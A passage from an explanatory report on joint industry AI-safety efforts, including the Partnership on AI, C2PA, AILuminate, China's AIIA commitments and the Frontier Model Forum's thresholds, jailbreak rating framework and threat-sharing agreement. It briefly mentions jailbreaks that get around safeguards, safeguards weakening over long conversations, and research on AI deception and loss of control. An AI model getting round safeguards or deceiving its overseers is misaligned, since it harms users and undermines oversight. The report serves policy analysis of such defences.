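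The Partnership continued the work in 2024 with GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where programmers share code. They brought together more than 50 experts to discuss safeguards for open models and who should be responsible for each. In 2025 the Partnership reported on how model providers were documenting the effects of their models after release, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cited the report.

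### Did any of this bind a company?

Of these measures, only the case-study rule clearly required companies to do something they might not have done otherwise. It required disclosure, and only from companies that had volunteered to support the framework. The annual reports mention no penalty for a late or missing case study.

No comparable rule made a company delay a release or run a test. The deployment guidance may have persuaded some developers to test more, but outsiders cannot tell, because developers did not have to publish the plans they had before reading it. A company could also decide that a safeguard the guidance recommended did not suit its model.

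In the two-lab example, this kind of guidance changes the payoffs only if outsiders can see which labs follow it. The case studies did give rivals and customers some evidence. In the softer version of the game, where trust matters, regular disclosure might persuade a lab that its rival will also be careful. But a company gives up much less by labelling AI-generated images than by holding back its best model for three months, so its record on labelling is weak evidence of how it would act in a close race.

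The Partnership has often measured its success by how much attention its work gets. Its 2023 report lists 6,600 downloads of new resources, 68 citations and more than 40 supporters or endorsers. These figures show that people found the work useful enough to read or recommend, but not how many companies changed a decision because of it.

### Many voices, general agreement

The large membership helped with problems that involved many kinds of organisation. A label on an AI-generated video does little good if the platform removes it or the newsroom does not understand it, so toolmakers, platforms, broadcasters and human rights groups all had to take part. According to the Partnership's timeline, conversations between members at a 2019 meeting inspired C2PA, a narrower coalition that develops a detailed technical standard for tracing where media came from.

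The Partnership's broad membership also made it a convenient source for governments. An official can cite guidance from a body that includes both Microsoft and the ACLU with less risk of seeming to take a company's side. In 2024 the Partnership's work appeared in documents from US agencies including NIST, the State Department and the Department of Labor. In 2025 it contributed to drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

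Fewer organisations agreed as the requests became more specific. More than 50 helped write the synthetic media framework and a similar number helped with the deployment guidance, but 18 signed up to use the framework and about ten endorsed the guidance. Some of this drop doesn't reflect disagreement, since a human rights group, for example, has no foundation model to deploy. The companies also had different business interests. Meta released models openly, while OpenAI mostly sold access to closed models, so guidance that both could accept had to cover both approaches without ruling either out.

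The Partnership also had to divide its attention. In 2024 its tax return listed five areas of work: labour and the economy, media, fairness and accountability, ABOUT ML, and safety-critical AI. The agenda was reasonable for a body with so many civil society members, but it left a small staff with limited time for the dangers of frontier models. Sharing confidential information would also have been difficult, because a lab that has found a serious weakness in its model is unlikely to describe it to more than a hundred organisations, some of which campaign against the lab's products. Some civil society members doubted that they had much influence. The digital rights group Access Now resigned, and critics accused bodies of this kind of ethics washing.

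### The Partnership in 2026

The Partnership had more than 150 partners by July 2026, according to Partnership on AI (2026). It welcomed five organisations in April, including MLCommons, the consortium that builds shared AI tests, and eight more joined in October to work on mental health.

In March 2026 the Partnership brought frontier labs together for a two-day workshop on how chatbots should respond to people who may be suicidal. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part, and OpenAI provided the venue, according to the Partnership's *When a Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*. Clinicians and people with experience of such crises also attended.

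The labs had a practical reason to meet. Some have found that their safeguards weaken over a long conversation and that users can get around them by rephrasing a request, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*. The article describes labs as working on these safeguards largely in isolation, without sharing what they learn. If one lab tells its rivals when its safeguards begin to fail, they can check their own models for the same fault, and the lab gives away little of commercial value. This makes mental health an easier subject for cooperation than the timing of a release.

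After the workshop, the Partnership published *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which draws partly on what the companies' representatives said there. It is now writing guidance on designing chatbots for these situations, with a first version due in late 2026 and a final one in 2027. It is modeling the guidance on the synthetic media framework, so it could again ask supporters to publish case studies.

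A second project addresses the lack of evidence about whether companies keep their promises. In July 2026 the Partnership announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record their work and its results, and an annual report that will assess those records. The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field "does not lack principles" but lacks proof of what good practice looks like. Partners have begun to contribute, and the public will have access in spring 2027.

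A working group that includes people from outside the Partnership will guide the report's methods. The Partnership calls the report independent, but organisations will supply their own entries in the hub, and only if they choose to. The report would come closer to the outside checking that Brundage and colleagues wanted if it also used evidence that the companies had not provided and named the companies that fell short.

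## What did other joint industry efforts between 2017 and 2023 coordinate?

While the Partnership wrote guidance on many subjects, AI companies also worked together on narrower or more technical projects. Five of these, none of which required a company to delay a model, show what rivals found easy to agree on: a joint statement on language models, an alliance for open models, a standard for tracing where media came from, a shared safety test, and a Chinese industry alliance that later collected safety promises.

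### Joint advice on language models

In June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to large language models, issued joint advice for other providers. Their *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) tells providers to ban uses such as spam and fraud, and to enforce the ban by filtering content, limiting how fast customers can send requests and approving applications before they go live. It also tells them to evaluate their models, document known weaknesses and publish what they learn about safety and misuse.

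Anthropic, Google and Microsoft added statements of support, so all four companies that would found the Forum a year later had written or welcomed the advice. Agreement probably came easily because the three companies that wrote it drew on their own experience of selling access to models, and were largely recommending what they already did. They did not say how much testing was enough or what result should stop a release. They also set up no formal sign-up or reporting, which makes adoption hard to measure.

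Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's centre for research on foundation models, welcomed the statement but wanted universities and civil society to help write more detailed principles. The Partnership's later deployment guidance came closer to what he wanted.

### The split over open models

The three companies hoped their advice would also help developers who released models openly, but some of it works only when a company runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back.

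Lazzaro (2023) described in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* how the industry had divided over openness by late 2023. Supporters said open models encouraged innovation and let outsiders see how AI works. Opponents worried about giving powerful models to people who would misuse them.

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, presented it as a challenge to the dominant AI companies. Its members planned to form working groups to build benchmarks, open models and a catalogue of vetted safety tools for developers. They also wanted better software for a wider range of AI chips, which suited chipmakers in the alliance such as AMD, Intel and Cerebras. The alliance had more than 50 founding members and collaborators, but that number gives little indication of how many developers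 use its tools.

Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, the four founders of the Forum, among the notable absentees from the Alliance. Those companies mostly kept the weights of their best models private, so they could treat control over access as part of safety. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, argued in the AI Alliance launch statement that more people can "work on safety" when companies develop AI openly.

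Each view suited the business of the companies that held it. A free model takes sales from a company that charges for access to a similar one, while Meta earned most of its money from advertising and could afford to give models away. Some supporters of open models complained that safety rules favoured large closed-model companies. Both views also had merit, since independent researchers can study a downloaded model more closely than one they reach through a company's servers, but a malicious user can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

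The two camps overlapped. The Partnership and MLCommons, whose work also involved Google and Microsoft, both joined the Alliance. Clegg also said that the Alliance's tools could help "whether models are shared openly or not". The camps could share tools much more easily than they could agree on when to release a model. If the closed labs held back a model with a dangerous ability, a developer outside their agreement could still publish the weights of a similar one, and nobody could withdraw them.

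### A signed history for media

C2PA, the media standards coalition, combined two earlier projects. According to C2PA, Adobe led one that helped creators claim authorship of their work, and Microsoft and the BBC led the other, which dealt with disinformation in news. The founders wanted one technical standard that any platform could adopt.

The standard is called Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or AI tool attaches a record of where a file came from and how it has changed, and signs it cryptographically. If someone later alters the file without adding a new signed entry, software can detect the mismatch, which is why Dublin Core's *C2PA Content Credentials* calls the label "tamper-evident". A labeled picture can still mislead, since a camera can sign a photo of a staged scene. People can also remove the label, so a missing one is weak evidence that a photo is fake until most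 genuine photos carry one.

In February 2026, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with working uses of the standard. This number probably includes many small participants, because the wider Adobe-led initiative had announced a similar milestone in Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*. The behavior of individual products is better evidence of adoption. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach credentials to every photo from the built-in camera app, according to Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added them only to AI-edited images, which PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) called backward, because ordinary photos then have nothing to show that they are real.

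C2PA launched a conformance programme in late 2025 in response to uneven use of the standard. The programme checks whether products handle the records correctly, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* points readers to a public list of those that do. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. It had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026), but that total also includes items identified through invisible watermarks and creators' own labels.

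Companies also gained a legal reason to label AI content when a European Union duty to do so took effect on 2 August 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *Unia każe oznaczać treści AI* (2026) reported the duty and warned that C2PA's standard, which goes further than the law, could help someone track people who take photos.

Apple raised a similar worry in September 2026 when it introduced its own system, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple (2026) argued that systems based on C2PA attach their records only after the camera has captured the image, so a failure anywhere in the later chain of edits can go unnoticed, and that the record may identify the photographer or the device. Reference Image signs the data at the sensor instead. Developers quickly found weaknesses in this system too, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). For example, someone could photograph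 a fake image displayed on a screen, and the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomed Apple's move but said it left questions unanswered. He and his colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS had discussed such features with Apple a decade earlier. Apple now shares C2PA's goal but did not rely on C2PA's method.

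### A shared safety test

MLCommons was already known for its tests of how fast computers run AI when its working group on AI risk released a safety test, AILuminate, in December 2024. Technical experts from Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop AILuminate alongside academics and civil society representatives, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

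The test sends a model many prompts that could draw out harmful answers. Other AI models then judge whether each answer breaks a common set of rules, as MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains. The first full version covered twelve kinds of hazard, but MLCommons limited it to English and to single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, so it could not detect safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. Frontier labs later discussed this problem at the Partnership's mental health workshop.

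For the first public results, MLCommons chose the companies of greatest public interest and worked with each to pick one cutting-edge model and one cheaper model. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons also offered its sponsors a place in the results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it gave them some say over which of their models the public would see.

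Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several frontier models were graded "Good" or "Very Good" in standard use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse. A customer who looked only at the standard grade would learn little about how well the model resists a determined attacker.

MLCommons has since found partners in Asia. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* names the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency, and Nasscom, India's technology trade association.

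### China's industry alliance

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is much closer to government than the other four efforts. China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and a think tank under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), serves as its secretariat. The alliance's early leadership included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and several universities, according to New America's *Translation*.

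This connection can give a voluntary promise more force. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) traces Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations and a pledge that AIIA working groups produced in 2019 and 2020. Companies that sign an AIIA pledge may therefore learn early what the law will require.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to put someone in charge of safety, have experts attack their models before each release or update, protect data and infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' limits. They also promised to study the risks of newer systems, such as AI agents.

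Singer compared this text with the Seoul commitments, which leading, mostly Western AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. Some of the language is identical. But the Seoul signatories agreed to define unacceptable dangers and plan what to do if a model reaches them, while signatories of the Chinese text agreed only to "realistic safety risk baselines". Signing either text did not guarantee compliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged in 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

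In July 2025, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) revised the commitments, adding a promise to cooperate internationally and putting more weight on preventing misuse. Five more companies had signed by then. CAICT also published 43 common ways of carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found them "relatively generic" and short on detail about individual companies.

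By February 2026 the alliance had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Much of its work promotes AI in industries such as farming and shipping, so only part of this growth concerns safety. That month 13 companies signed separate commitments on AI agents, and CAICT extended its safety benchmark to cover deception and loss of control.

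Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that CAICT had usually published its test results without naming the companies, so customers could not use them to choose a developer. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks in the new benchmark.

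Few bodies included companies from both the United States and China. Baidu left the Partnership, the AI Alliance's launch list had no Chinese company, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit. The exceptions were mostly technical. Alibaba sat on MLCommons' founding board, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, owns Volcano Engine, one of the first companies to sign the AIIA commitments. US limits on chip exports gave Chinese companies a reason to organise separately. Reuters' *Top China AI Firms Form Alliances to Counter US Export Bans* (2025) reported two new alliances meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology. A US lab and a Chinese lab may therefore promise similar tests without being able to check each other.

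### Why a standard is easier than a delay

The five efforts asked for different things, but a company could meet all of these requests and still release its next model on schedule.

| Effort | What it asks of a company | What happens if the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Joint advice of 2022 | Follow general advice on misuse, testing and disclosure | The text names no consequence |
| AI Alliance | Contribute to open models, tools and research | The launch statement names no consequence |
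| C2PA | Add signed records to media | Its product does not qualify for the list of conforming products |
| MLCommons safety test | Let testers put prompts to a model | The model gets a lower grade, possibly in public |
| AIIA safety commitments | Set up a safety team, test models and disclose their limits | The text names no penalty, but earlier pledges led to regulation |

An example shows why companies might keep to a media standard even if no one enforces it. Suppose two companies can each adopt a shared standard or keep their own system. If both adopt the standard, each earns 5 because their products can read each other's records. A company that adopts it alone earns 1, since it has paid for the change and gained nothing, and a company that keeps its own system earns 2. Once both have adopted the standard, a company that leaves loses 3, whereas in the two-lab race, a lab that breaks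 an agreement to be careful gains 2.

Each company still needs some confidence at the start that the other will adopt the standard. If it puts that probability at *p*, adopting is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 2 when *p* is above one quarter. This helps explain why standards bodies publicise each new member. It also suggests why Apple could use its own system instead. Apple calls the iPhone the world's most popular camera, and a company with that many users may earn more from its own system than from a shared one.

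A shared test is easy for companies to accept for a different reason. Each company doesn't have to design its own test, and it can keep its model's design secret because the testers need only the model's answers. A bad result may be embarrassing, but the company decides what to do about it. Promising to delay a model is harder because the company gives up time, one of the main things it competes for.

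If a government or a large customer refused to buy any model below a certain grade on a safety test, a lab with a failing model would have to fix it before making the sale, even if a rival was about to overtake it. The first version of AILuminate would be a poor basis for such a rule, because a model can get a good grade for its behavior in ordinary use and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

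## What is the Frontier Model Forum and what has it produced?

The Forum's four founders announced it on 26 July 2023, five days after making voluntary commitments to the US government. These were public promises that no law obliges a company to keep. Amazon, Inflection and Meta made the same commitments, according to the White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments, including having people inside and outside the company attack its models to find flaws, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and publishing reports on what each important new model can and cannot do.

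In the second commitment, each company promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards on frontier AI safety. The companies could also use it to exchange information about new dangers and attempts to get around safeguards. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations covered much the same issues. Eight more companies made commitments that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

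*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the research group GovAI, says the Forum lent weight to the July promises but notes that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not members. The promises did not require a new organisation. Five of the seven companies had a director on the Partnership's board in 2023 and could have tried to do the work there. But the Partnership was too large for confidential discussion of a model's weaknesses, and a small body of only frontier labs avoids that problem.

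### Aims and legal form

At the launch, Anthropic (2023) and the other founders gave the Forum four aims. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now lists three of them as its mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It no longer includes the fourth, supporting AI applications for problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum's agenda is much narrower than the Partnership's, as it now concentrates on severe threats to public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

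The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and trade associations. The law allows such groups to lobby, but the Forum states that it does not.

By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed five submissions to US government consultations, as well as testimony to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that June. US disclosure law generally does not treat either as lobbying, so the Forum's statement about lobbying can be accurate even though it takes part in policy debates. Its members remain free to lobby on their own. Confino (2023) reported concern at the launch about how much influence the industry would have over policy.

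### Who can join

The founders first defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this excluded every model already on the market. The Forum now uses a broader definition for membership, which covers general-purpose models that outperform all other models in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. A company whose newest model is eight months behind the leader's could still qualify.

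Besides capability, the Frontier Model Forum requires a record of safety work and a commitment to take part in its activities and help pay for them for at least three years, according to its *Membership* page. For the safety record, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and publish guidelines for managing them. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations.

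One requirement that bears directly on racing is that a member must have processes for reviewing the safety of its models and show that these "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release. The published criteria do not specify what result must cause a delay, how long the delay should last, or a procedure for expelling a member that weakens its reviews after joining. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026 and was still supporting the Forum's work that November. Dropping the promise did not necessarily break the membership rule, since a company can delay a model without having promised to.

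Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum, they had to show, like the founders, that they were building or deploying frontier models and that safety measures were part of their development process. Meta had launched the AI Alliance with IBM only five months earlier, so it now belonged both to the main alliance for open models and to a body founded by companies with mostly closed models.

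The Forum had announced no other new members by September 2026. The most obvious US absentee is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) counts it as a frontier AI company alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, although the published criteria do not exclude companies by country. Absent companies may never have applied, so their absence does not show that they failed to meet the membership criteria. Even a standard that all six members agree on therefore leaves out some of their competitors.

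### Who runs it and who pays

Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Forum and answers to a board of representatives from its members. The Partnership on AI, by contrast, has directors from outside the industry. The Forum's founders had promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance does not list one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one for each member. Most work in policy or public affairs. Anthropic's director is its head of global affairs, OpenAI's is its head of national security policy, and those from Google DeepMind and Meta also have policy titles. Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer. Only Amazon's director has a title that suggests technical work, a global AI and machine learning role at its cloud business. Policy executives are well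 placed to agree on a public document, but they probably have less influence over when their company trains or releases a model. The Forum's working groups, however, include technical staff and outside experts.

Fees from the six members fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Programmes received 55 percent of the budget in the first year and 61 percent in the second, or about $1.1 million and $1.8 million if the Forum spent all its revenue. Administration fell from 42 to 35 percent, while development, which for a non-profit usually means fundraising, rose from 3 to 4 percent. The Forum's fiscal 2025 revenue was only a third of the Partnership on AI's 2024 income.

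### What it has published

By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The table groups the main ones by workstream, the Forum's name for its areas of work, and places the more recent ones by subject.

| Workstream | Main publications |
|---|---|
| AI-Bio | Types of biosafety test (December 2024), what to disclose about the results (March 2025), a shared danger threshold (May 2025), types of safeguard (July 2025), AI agents that use biological tools (July 2026) |
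| AI-Cyber | AI for cyber defence (November 2024), managing advanced cyber risks (February 2026), rating jailbreaks (November 2026) |
| AI Security | Basic security practices for labs (July 2024), security practices for AI agents (June 2026) |
| Frontier AI Frameworks | Briefs on evaluations, thresholds and the parts of a framework (2024 and early 2025), technical reports on capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments (April to August 2025) |

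In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The Forum published a research update on nuclear security in January 2026, and by April its website listed a nuclear workstream.

The frameworks workstream connects the others. A frontier AI framework is a company's published rules for identifying the main risks from its models, deciding what level of dangerous capability calls for more caution, testing whether a model has reached that level, and adding safeguards if it has. All six members have published one that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum says it played a key role in pioneering these frameworks, but some of the credit belongs to the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which also asked companies to set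 such limits.

Safety frameworks depend on thresholds, the points at which a company has to take further action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that thresholds inform decisions about whether to develop a model further or deploy it. A company could base a threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on an unacceptable probability of harm, which is closer to what matters but very hard to estimate. Most companies have settled on the model's capabilities, which are a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to assess than the probability of harm.

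Publishing detailed results from tests of an AI model's biological weapons risks gives other labs and the public useful evidence, but it may also draw attention to ways of misusing AI. The Frontier ModelForum's biology brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore sorts information into what labs should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts and what they should keep private. This helps protect dangerous details, but a lab that decides for itself which tier applies could also use the scheme to withhold an embarrassing result.

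Another brief in the series, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), classifies safeguards that developers can use to stop people with legitimate access to a model from misusing it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that are hard to see when a lab tests each one alone. A lab that carefully tests only its model could therefore miss a danger that appears once a user connects it to other tools.

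These advisory documents give a company a vocabulary and a list of sensible practices, but the company's own framework determines what it does. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan by three members to create a separate self-regulatory body, so these companies may want something the Forum does not provide.

### A shared threshold for biological risk

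*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2025, is the Forum's clearest attempt at a common standard. It compares the members' frameworks and finds that all six contain a version of the same threshold, which the Forum calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

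The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence because no single test can establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. Benchmarks measure a model's knowledge, and red-team exercises with biosafety experts test whether it can produce or evaluate dangerous ideas. Uplift studies test whether non-experts do better with the model than with other resources. The Forum admits that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough.

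According to the Forum, crossing the threshold should mainly inform decisions about further risk assessments or stronger safeguards. It does not require a company to stop training or cancel a release. This is because information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, since a person would also need a laboratory and dangerous materials. That is a fair point about risk, but it means two labs could agree that their models had crossed the threshold and still respond very differently.

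The members' definitions also differ. The table shows who a model would have to help to meet each company's threshold in May 2025, and which resources the company would compare the model with.

| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources from 2023 |
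| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | No baseline in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Publicly available research or tools |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled person at its "high" level, a low-skilled one at "critical" | No baseline in the threshold |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

The choice of baseline can decide the result. In an invented example, a novice has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 4 percent with those of 2023 and 8 percent with everything available today. A new model raises the chance to 10 percent, which is five times the 2021 figure and two and a half times the 2023 figure, but only a quarter more than today's. A company using the 2021 baseline might therefore decide that the model had crossed the threshold when a company using today's might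 not.

A baseline that moves forward every year has another weakness when labs release models in quick succession. If each of five new models raises the chance by a quarter over the one before, no single release looks like a large step, yet together they triple the chance. Each lab could also point to its rivals' models to argue that its own adds little danger. The Forum recognises this "shifting goalpost" problem. It says a baseline fixed at one year avoids the problem but may become too rigid as the world changes, and it has left the choice open.

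It also left open what "significant" means. Members describe the necessary help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that each developer has to use its own judgement, which makes results hard to compare between companies. The only threshold all members share is for help to low-skilled people. Some members also have thresholds for help to trained scientists or state weapons programmes, but these vary more.

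The brief is still useful because a lab that knows its rivals are watching for roughly the same danger has a little more reason to trust them, and a regulator has a starting point for a stricter rule. But an agreement to be careful needs a standard clear enough for others to recognise a breach. A lab that wanted to go fast could choose a recent baseline, set a high bar for "significant" and ask for more evidence without contradicting the brief. An honest lab could also struggle to tell how dangerous its models are, as Anthropic did when its own biological tests were inconclusive.

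### Rating jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum released a more detailed tool, a framework for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened it to CVSS, a widely used system for scoring software flaws. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little practical use, while others could give an attacker dangerous abilities. Without a common scale, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently or fix minor ones before serious ones, according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

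The framework combines scores in four categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two cover what an attacker would gain from the jailbreak, and the last two cover how easily the attacker could find and use it.

The categories closely resemble those in a draft that Anthropic published in early July. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described the draft as a way to help companies and governments discuss these risks. The Forum did not credit the draft in its announcement, so the two may simply have drawn on the same discussions. Anthropic explains in more detail how such a scale can work. It adds up the scores from its four categories to reach a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger,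 but they may not lower it.

Anthropic also measures an attacker's gain against the tools that exist at the time. A jailbreak that reveals a software flaw nobody else can find gets a high score for capability gain, but the score falls to zero once ordinary security tools can detect it. A moving baseline makes more sense for software than for biology, because defenders can repair a known software flaw. But ratings will go out of date, and companies will have to repeat them.

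The Forum calls the first version of the framework preliminary. It is testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It is also accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. Security staff or executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the framework in the announcement. Nobody from Meta did, but this is only weak evidence that Meta objects.

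A common scale could make it harder for a company to play down a serious jailbreak, especially if outside researchers also use it and publish their scores. The scale also requires little of a company trying to stay ahead, because the Forum presents the ratings as a way to decide which problems to fix first, and a company can do that while still selling its model.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's members have also paid for research by other organisations through the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 as a $12 million programme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did the philanthropist and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropic organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation.

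According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round for work on biosafety tests, ways to address dangerous capabilities and methods for detecting deception by AI systems. In its second round, in November 2025, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, but Meserole's letter in the same report gives a total of more than $10 million. The difference may come from grants that the Forum made directly.

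The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. This brought the fund closer to the companies whose models its grantees study. An organisation that hopes for another grant may be reluctant to publish a harsh finding about a member, although nothing in the annual report suggests that this has happened. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research.

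One result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed. It uses 322 expert-checked questions, many with original photographs or microscope images, to measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. This help is relevant to the Forum's biosafety threshold because an untrained person may be able to find written instructions but not know what to do when an experiment fails. A high score would be a warning sign, but it would not show that a novice could use the model's answers successfully in a laboratory.

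SecureBio's test is a working example of pooled safety research, since company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, has written roughly 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with bacterial threats. When the Forum published its annual report, Nemesys was still checking whether releasing the prompts would be dangerous.

The fund is tiny beside the members' other spending. Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to its data centres, according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. At that rate, the two rounds of grants would pay for a little over five hours of computing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the members also fund their own safety research, and a good test can be valuable without costing much. But the grants are too small to change the cost of careful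 development much. A lab that uses the virology test still has to pay for the rest of its safety work and accept a delay to its model if the result is bad.

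## What information do rivals share through the Forum?

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange warnings about flaws in models. Such a warning may save a rival a good deal of work. The date comes from *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's page tracking the scheme.

The Forum had spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and which legal protections they needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had already helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had found.

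### What the agreement covers

The agreement covers three kinds of information, and only when they relate to serious risks to national security or public safety, such as CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

| Kind of information | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces they leave |
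| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, acting without human control |

A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. A company may detect threats, monitor its systems for misuse, check its own models for a reported weakness, strengthen its safeguards, improve its safety tests and prepare for incidents. It may also train a model to close a known safety gap, do safety research and write internal safety rules. Using a rival's report to make a model better at ordinary programming would fall outside the list.

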